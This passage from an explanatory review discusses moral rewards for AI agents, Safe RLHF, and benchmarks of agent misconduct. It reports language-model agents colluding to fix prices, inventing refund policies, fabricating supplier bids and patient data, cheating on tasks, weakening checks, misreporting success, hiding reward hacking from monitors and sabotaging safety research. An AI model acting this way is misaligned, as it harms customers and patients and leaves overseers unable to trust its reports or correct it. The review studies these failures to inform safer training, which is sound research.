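The reasoning reward came from another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as a judge. It scored each response from 0 to 4, based on whether the reasoning was sound, followed a duty-based ethic and supported the action taken. It also marked down attempts to game the score. Singh did not check these scores against people's moral judgements.

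The models then faced 30 short stories about matters such as corruption and whistleblowing, each with four choices. Every choice had a harm score between 0 and 1. The models made these choices first under normal conditions and then under adversarial personas, which are instructions to take on a character that disregards morality. The table gives the normal harm score, followed by the average increase under the personas:

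| Training | Gemma 27B | Gemma 9B | Llama 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.048, +0.162 | 0.050, +0.180 | 0.086, +0.046 |
| Game payoff | 0.046, +0.153 | 0.083, +0.134 | 0.069, +0.071 |
| Payoff and action reward | 0.035, +0.032 | 0.072, +0.046 | 0.065, +0.043 |
| Payoff and reasoning reward | 0.032, +0.031 | 0.067, +0.061 | 0.072, +0.027 |

Both moral rewards made the larger Gemma model much more resistant to the personas, and they worked nearly equally well. The smaller Gemma model also became more resistant, but its normal harm score was higher after training than before. The Llama results are too uncertain to show whether one method worked better than the other.

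Singh ran a larger test on the 27B model, with 205 stories and five training seeds, and included adversarial personas in a quarter of the training episodes. The harm score rose by 0.175 for the untrained model, 0.045 with the action reward and 0.030 with the reasoning reward. It rose by 0.168 with a random reward and the same exposure to personas, so exposure alone does not explain the improvement.

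The difference between 0.045 and 0.030 is statistically clear, but it doesn't show that rewarding reasoning is better in general. The 27B model cooperated in over 95% of rounds before any moral training, so the action reward applied to fewer than 1% of its responses, while Singh's judge scored every response. A fairer test would use a game in which the model often behaves badly before training, so that the action reward would apply more often.

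The action reward was so rare that a model trained with it received almost the same rewards as one trained on the game payoff alone. Yet in the first test its harm score rose by only 0.032 under the personas, compared with 0.153 for the payoff-only model. Singh suggests that rare rewards may still push training in a consistent direction. He acknowledges that any equally rare reward might have the same effect, whatever its moral content, and he did not test one.

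The reasoning result has a similar gap, because the random reward had the same range as the judge's scores but no pattern for the model to learn. Using a judge that scored a non-moral quality, such as clarity, would show whether the improvement depended on moral content or just on consistent feedback.

### How learned detectors fail

A learned detector can attach the wrong label. The RoBERTa model in Jiminy Cricket was right on only 63.4% of a hard set of moral questions. The 88.8% average accuracy of Mujtaba and colleagues' classifiers is misleading because most choices are harmless. Their classifier for killing caught 94% of killings, but its published scores imply that only about one in nine of the choices it flagged involved killing. For the unfairness classifier, the scores imply that about one in 75 flagged choices was unfair.

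Mujtaba and colleagues accept these false alarms as the safer kind of error. Their method also makes them less damaging because it compares the choices within a scene. If the classifier overstates the harm of every choice by the same amount, their order does not change. By contrast, when a penalty applies whenever a score passes a threshold, each false alarm teaches the agent to avoid something harmless. How a detector handles uncertainty also matters. When Hendrycks and colleagues replaced their threshold with a penalty proportional to the detector's score, harm rose from 1.90 to 2.42 and progress through the games fell.

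The definition of harm that a detector learns also affects which harms it prevents. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a detector trained on how pleasant situations are instead of on right and wrong. Total harm was higher, at 2.44, but the most serious harm fell by about a quarter. A designer comparing only total harm would therefore reject the detector that better prevented the most serious harm.

A second failure occurs when an agent finds wording that the detector doesn't flag. The Jiminy Cricket detector reads only the command, so if a game accepts several commands for the same theft, the agent can use whichever one sounds innocent. The students' labels would still record a theft because they are attached to the event in the game's code.

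A language model that writes out its reasoning has many more ways to do this. Singh warns that it could learn to write at greater length, hedge, or name ethical theories because the judge rewards those features. It could also move towards the judge's own moral views, which nobody would notice without comparing the judge with people. The part of the score that checks whether the reasoning supports the action should catch the most obvious cases. But as Singh notes, Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that training pressure on a model's written reasoning can teach it to hide reward hacking instead of stopping.

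The third failure is that a model learns to talk about ethics without acting on it. Singh concludes that reasoning rewards may cause this in small models. His evidence is that the judge gave a 2-billion-parameter model nearly the same score every time (standard deviation 0.01). That explanation seems incomplete, because a constant score gives a model no more reason to change its words than its actions. The model may have learned very little from the judge.

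The 27B model provides clearer evidence that answers and conduct can diverge, although in the opposite direction. After training with either moral reward, it made less harmful choices in the stories, but its accuracy on yes-or-no questions about right and wrong fell from 78% to 66.5%. Singh ruled out formatting errors as the cause, so the model's judgements had changed. Measuring only choices or only answers would have made the training look like either a clear success or a clear failure.

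### Separate models for helpfulness and harm

Companies usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the chatbot trains to score highly with that model. If people give a single overall preference, each of them has to weigh helpfulness against harm. For example, a detailed answer to a question about committing murder is helpful in one sense but dangerous.

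In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Workers first decided whether each answer was safe in all of 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of answers once for each quality. The researchers trained a reward model R on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model C on the harmlessness rankings.

Both models use the same formula for comparisons. The predicted probability that people find answer A more helpful than answer B is

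1 ÷ (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

so a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The cost model works in the same way, but it also learns from the safety labels to place the boundary between safe and harmful at 0. A cost of 2 means an 88% chance that the answer is harmful, and a cost of −2 means a 12% chance.

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most 0. Because this is hard to guarantee, they used a cap on the average and trained with the Lagrangian method:

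maximise average R, subject to average C + d ≤ 0

The term d is a safety margin, and a larger d makes the cap stricter. In the courtyard, the lowest possible cost was 0, but here a safe answer has a negative cost and can offset a harmful one. If half the chatbot's answers have a cost of 2 and half have a cost of −2, the average is 0, so the chatbot meets the cap with d = 0 even though half its answers are harmful. With d = 1, up to a quarter of its answers could still be harmful.

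Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, in three rounds. From the second round, they added new questions that had provoked harmful answers. On their test questions, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and human judges also found the answers more helpful. Much of this improvement may be due to the new data collected in each round, so it doesn't measure the effect of the constraint.

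Two other comparisons test parts of the method separately. In the first, workers gave a single overall preference for the answers from the first round. They agreed with one another 61.7% of the time, compared with 69.0% when they judged helpfulness alone and 66.5% when they judged safety alone. A chatbot trained on the overall preferences became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF.

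The second comparison kept the separate models but replaced the constraint with a fixed penalty, R − λC. Dai and colleagues tried weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. Low weights made the model less harmless, and high weights made it less helpful. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but the constrained model was still more helpful and more harmless.

This result supports the Lagrangian method as a practical way to train this chatbot, but it does not show that a constraint can achieve something a penalty cannot. Under the convex-hull argument, no method can beat a full range of well-trained penalty agents on averages, but Dai and colleagues measured how often GPT-4 preferred each chatbot's answers to Alpaca's. A model can win more of these comparisons without having a better average. Changing λ during training may also have helped the model learn, or a weight between those tested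 might have done as well.

The cost model remained a weak point. It correctly classified 95.6% of answers as safe or harmful in the first round, but about 85% in the next two, which included the more difficult questions. A constraint on cost applies to the cost model's estimate of harm, so the constraint is easier to meet when the cost model scores a harmful answer as safe.

Later researchers have changed the constraint, the training method or both. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several of these designs. HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the cap on average cost with a guarantee that the model will be safe with high probability. RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs, which addresses the problem of safe answers offsetting harmful ones. SafeDPO (2025) uses supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends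 the Lagrangian method to models that handle images as well as text.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty, so the choice between a fixed and an adjustable weight is still open for language models too.

The 2026 paper's own method, LARA, leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model writes its answer. Like steering in MACHIAVELLI, this lets a designer change the balance without retraining. But anyone who can run the model without LARA can get the model's original behaviour.

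## Misconduct observed in language-model agents given a goal

Studies of commercial language-model agents usually begin after training has finished, unlike the gridworld and survival-game experiments. The researchers give a model a goal in a prompt, such as making a profit or passing a test, and record what it does. They rarely know which rewards the developer used, and most do not vary any reward function. Their studies can show that capable agents break rules in pursuit of a goal, and sometimes that rewording the prompt changes how often they do, but seldom which reward would have prevented the violations.

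### A year of running a vending machine

Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon Labs, which tests AI models in realistic business settings. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*, 20 commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek v3.2, each ran a simulated vending business for a year with the goal of maximising profit. Each agent started with $500 and a small stock of crisps and soft drinks. It had to find suppliers, negotiate wholesale prices, set its own prices and deal with complaints. The researchers neither told the agents to break rules nor forbade them to.

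Agents refused refunds by claiming that defects were normal product variation, and invented company policies to avoid processing returns. In experiments where four agents shared a market and could email one another, agents colluded to fix prices. Three of them formed a cartel they named the Bay Street Triumvirate. It broke up when one agent discovered that another was undercutting the agreed prices, which it called a "declaration of war".

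Cooperation between the agents was the good outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the vending market it harmed customers, whose losses did not appear in any agent's profit. Rewarding the agents for their combined payoff, which made Tennant and colleagues' utilitarian agents cooperate, would therefore have strengthened the cartel.

Agents also paid $2 a day to operate and a fee for the text they processed, so reasoning about a complaint reduced profit even if the agent then refused the refund. In the reasoning logs, agents went from deciding carefully about refunds to dismissing most requests, often without reviewing them. The fee seems to have caused this, but the Gazette doesn't mention a comparison with agents that could reason for free.

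Soltes says the agents committed the misconduct deliberately to maximise profit. The logs may well show that the agents gave this as their reason. It is harder to say how much the goal contributed, because no agents in the reported experiments had a different goal, such as treating customers fairly while covering costs. The Gazette also describes kinds of misconduct but not how often each occurred.

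We can learn even less from the study about training rewards, because profit was a goal in the prompt and the models had finished training before they sold anything. The results don't show what a model would learn if profit were its reward, or how large a fine for each wrongly refused refund would have to be to deter such refusals.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that, in a later run by Andon Labs, Claude Opus 5 reached a record mean balance of $11,182 after a simulated year of competition and fabricated supplier bids along the way. Ranking agents by final balance has the same weakness as ranking couriers by their own return, since a dollar gained by deception counts as much as any other.

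### Pressure to meet a target

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests what an agent does when its target conflicts with its rules, whereas the vending agents had no stated rules. The benchmark, ODCV-Bench, contains 40 simulated office tasks, nearly half of them in health care and medical research. The tasks involve files, scripts and reports, unlike the adventure stories of MACHIAVELLI.

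In one task, an agent recruits patients for a clinical trial. Its instructions allow only patients who meet the medical criteria, but also require it to send at least 50 invitations to eligible patients. The database contains 30 eligible patients and 25 whose test results are slightly too high. One model, MiniMax-M2.7, treated the 25 results as possible data-entry errors without evidence and replaced them with values that met the criteria.

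Each task has two versions. One mentions the target and what depends on it, while the other orders the agent to reach it. The rules, files and tools are the same. A panel of language models rated each run from 0 to 5 for severity, and a median of 3 or more counted as a violation. The researchers also asked each model to judge its own runs afterwards. The table gives results for six of the 12 models, with totals calculated from the published counts:

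| Model | Violations, target mentioned | Violations, target ordered | Violations the model later judged unethical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | none to judge |
| GPT-5.5 | 25% | 18% | 82% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28% | 45% | 90% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 43% | 45% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45% | 43% | 89% |
| Grok 4.20 | 56% | 69% | 94% |
| All 12 models | 29% | 34% | 83% |

The direct order made only a small difference overall. The agent committed a violation in both versions in 109 pairs of runs, only with the order in 50 pairs, and only without it in 30. Li and colleagues call the last group "proactive deception" and suggest that an order may trigger a model's training to refuse, while softer wording does not. That is possible, but each model attempted each version only once, so some of the 30 may reflect only small differences in wording.

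Both versions mention the target, so comparing them measures the effect of an order, not of pressure. Li and colleagues conclude from the high rates of misconduct in the softer version that pressure alone can override a model's ethical rules, but to test this they would need a third version with the same task and no target.

The models' judgements of their own runs suggest that most violations did not happen because the models were unable to recognise wrongdoing. But it is easier to recognise a violation when grading a finished run than during a task, so the 83% figure doesn't prove that the agents had identified the problem before they acted.

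The setting also had a large effect. In two tasks that required almost the same analysis of experimental data, the models committed violations in 66.7% of runs when the analysis was for a journal article and 4.5% when it was for the renewal of a research grant. A benchmark with more tasks like the first would raise every model's violation rate, so the overall percentages are not estimates of how often agents misbehave at work.

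Li and colleagues recommend training agents to treat ethical and legal rules as limits on which plans are available, rather than as penalties to trade off against the task. This amounts to choosing a constraint or an action filter over a weighted penalty. Their experiment doesn't test that choice, because it compares finished models rather than training methods, and they acknowledge that the benchmark supports no causal claims about training.

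*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tests agents both with and without pressure. The researchers give the agents a safe tool and a harmful one, tell them that both achieve the same result, and explicitly warn them against the harmful one. They then add increasing pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of money. The four models they examined most closely all chose the harmful tool more often under high pressure than under none. Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 79.0% of the time.

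The tool's name also affected the choice. OpenAI's o4-mini chose the harmful tool 15.8% of the time when the name revealed the harm and 59.3% of the time when the name sounded harmless, even though the description and warning were the same. The Jiminy Cricket detector, which read only the command, had a similar weakness.

The safe tool in PropensityBench always returns an error, so an agent that refuses to use the harmful tool has to leave the task unfinished. The benchmark therefore measures how readily an agent gives up a task to avoid harm. An agent that fails this test might still prefer a safe method if one worked.

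### Telling an agent not to cheat

A prohibition in a prompt resembles a constraint, but nothing enforces it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three prompts. The first did not mention cheating, the second added an instruction to solve the task legitimately, and the third listed forbidden behaviour, with a warning that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% with the first prompt to 8.5% with the third.

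That is a reduction of about three-quarters without any retraining. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt, and four cheated more than before. The increases may be partly chance, since each model attempted each task once per prompt and one extra case of cheating adds about 4 percentage points. The remaining cheating also shifted from one kind to another. Because the strictest prompt combined a list with a threat, the result doesn't show whether the agents responded to clearer rules or to the stated penalty.

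Cheating also inflated the ordinary scores. When the models were given no instruction about cheating, they passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. A developer who rewarded every pass would have rewarded cheating in more than a third of the passing runs.

An earlier test had found much less benefit from prohibitions. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces results published in 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models:

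| Instruction about cheating | Attempts with reward hacking |
| --- | --- |
| None | 80% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |

All four figures are multiples of 5, which suggests few attempts per instruction, so the differences between them may mean little. They still show that asking politely was not a reliable remedy. It is unclear why the later prohibitions worked better, because the two studies used different models and tasks, and METR's instructions were milder than Kouremetis's strictest one.

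Prohibitions also have a limited effect when a person asks for the misconduct. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found that machine agents were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully unethical instructions. Task-specific prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

### Large differences between models

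On 1 December 2026, TechCrunch reported on public tests from Gray Swan, an AI safety company. Gray Swan's announcement (2026) lists five models from OpenAI and Anthropic with the lowest rates of reward hacking, between 0.7% and 9.5%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on TechCrunch's report, gives rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra over 25 scenarios, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The announcement and the iAfrica article differ slightly on the lowest rate and on the version of Astra.

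IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes another benchmark, CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate, at 11%, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, at 39%. Any OpenAI model in that ranking must therefore have cheated at least 39% of the time, far above the 0.8% that iAfrica reports. The OpenAI models may have been different versions, but differences between the tests probably explain part of the gap. Grok and Gemini did badly on both tests.

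Agents may also conceal what they have done. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit to cheating when asked. An evaluator therefore needs records of an agent's actions as well as the agent's account of them.

Newer models do not consistently behave better. Li and colleagues ran ODCV-Bench on earlier models from nine product families. The violation rate rose from 40.0% to 62.8% between two versions of Grok and from 6.3% to 21.2% between two versions of GPT. No other family's rate changed by more than chance could explain. Pan and colleagues found that larger networks exploited some faulty rewards more, but Rogero describes conflicting results for language models. Two studies found that more capable models generally cheated more,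 though one developer's models were an exception in each. A third study found that more capable models cheated less.

All these rates come from tests that offer an opportunity to cheat. For ordinary use, Rogero cites the research organisation Transluce, which analysed real coding sessions and found high rates both of agents misrepresenting their success and of agents weakening the checks on their work. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained flagrant or highly consequential cases.

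### When training rewards cheating

When models respond differently to the same prompt, the difference must come from the models themselves, and training is an obvious possible cause. Developers rarely publish enough detail to trace a behaviour to a particular reward, but OpenAI did so in April 2026 for a harmless case. Rogero recounts that the company had built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality, and that it happened to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on those scores learned to mention such creatures, and OpenAI then used their answers to train further models, which strengthened the habit.

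Rewarding a model for its test score can unintentionally teach it to cheat. Rogero describes a 2026 experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive AI behaviour, tested what the model o3 does when a person's instructions conflict with what the grading program rewards. The model strongly favoured what the program rewarded, and more so as training went on. Rogero also writes that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were apparently trying to cheat on their assigned tests.

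Anthropic studied the wider effects of such training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025. "Production RL" is the kind of reinforcement learning that developers use for commercial models. The training rewarded high scores, even when the model got them by cheating. According to Rogero, once the model had learned to cheat on the faulty tasks, it also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research.

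Anthropic tried several changes to training. Adding reinforcement learning from human feedback removed the misconduct from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested the model only in conversation would have thought the problem was solved.

A more successful change was inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions tell the model that reward hacking is acceptable. The reward stays the same and the model may still cheat during training, but cheating no longer means disobeying its instructions. Rogero writes that researchers do not understand well why the method is effective and that later work has found gaps in it. Anthropic recommends using it alongside other safeguards.

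*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found a similar pattern in a separate experiment. Misalignment rose clearly once models began to reward hack, but not in training runs where the model never learned to do so. Some other difference between the runs could explain this. Inoculation prompts provide stronger evidence because the researchers chose which models received them. Models given these prompts learned to reward hack, yet their misalignment scores were very close to those of models that never had.

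The researchers also tried to produce the same protection by training a model on synthetic documents meant to instil the belief that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model then expressed this belief far more often, even in debate and under adversarial prompts, but the training did not prevent the wider misalignment. What the model said about ethics was a poor guide to what it had learned to do, as with Singh's models, whose choices improved while their answers about right and wrong got worse.

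Inoculation limits how far misconduct spreads, whereas a penalty is meant to stop the cheating itself. Rogero cites a 2026 report by the Qwen Team, a group of AI developers, as evidence that monitoring and penalising patterns of activity linked to cheating reduces it but does not eliminate it. Penalising a model's stated reasoning is riskier, because Baker and colleagues found that this can teach the model to hide its cheating.
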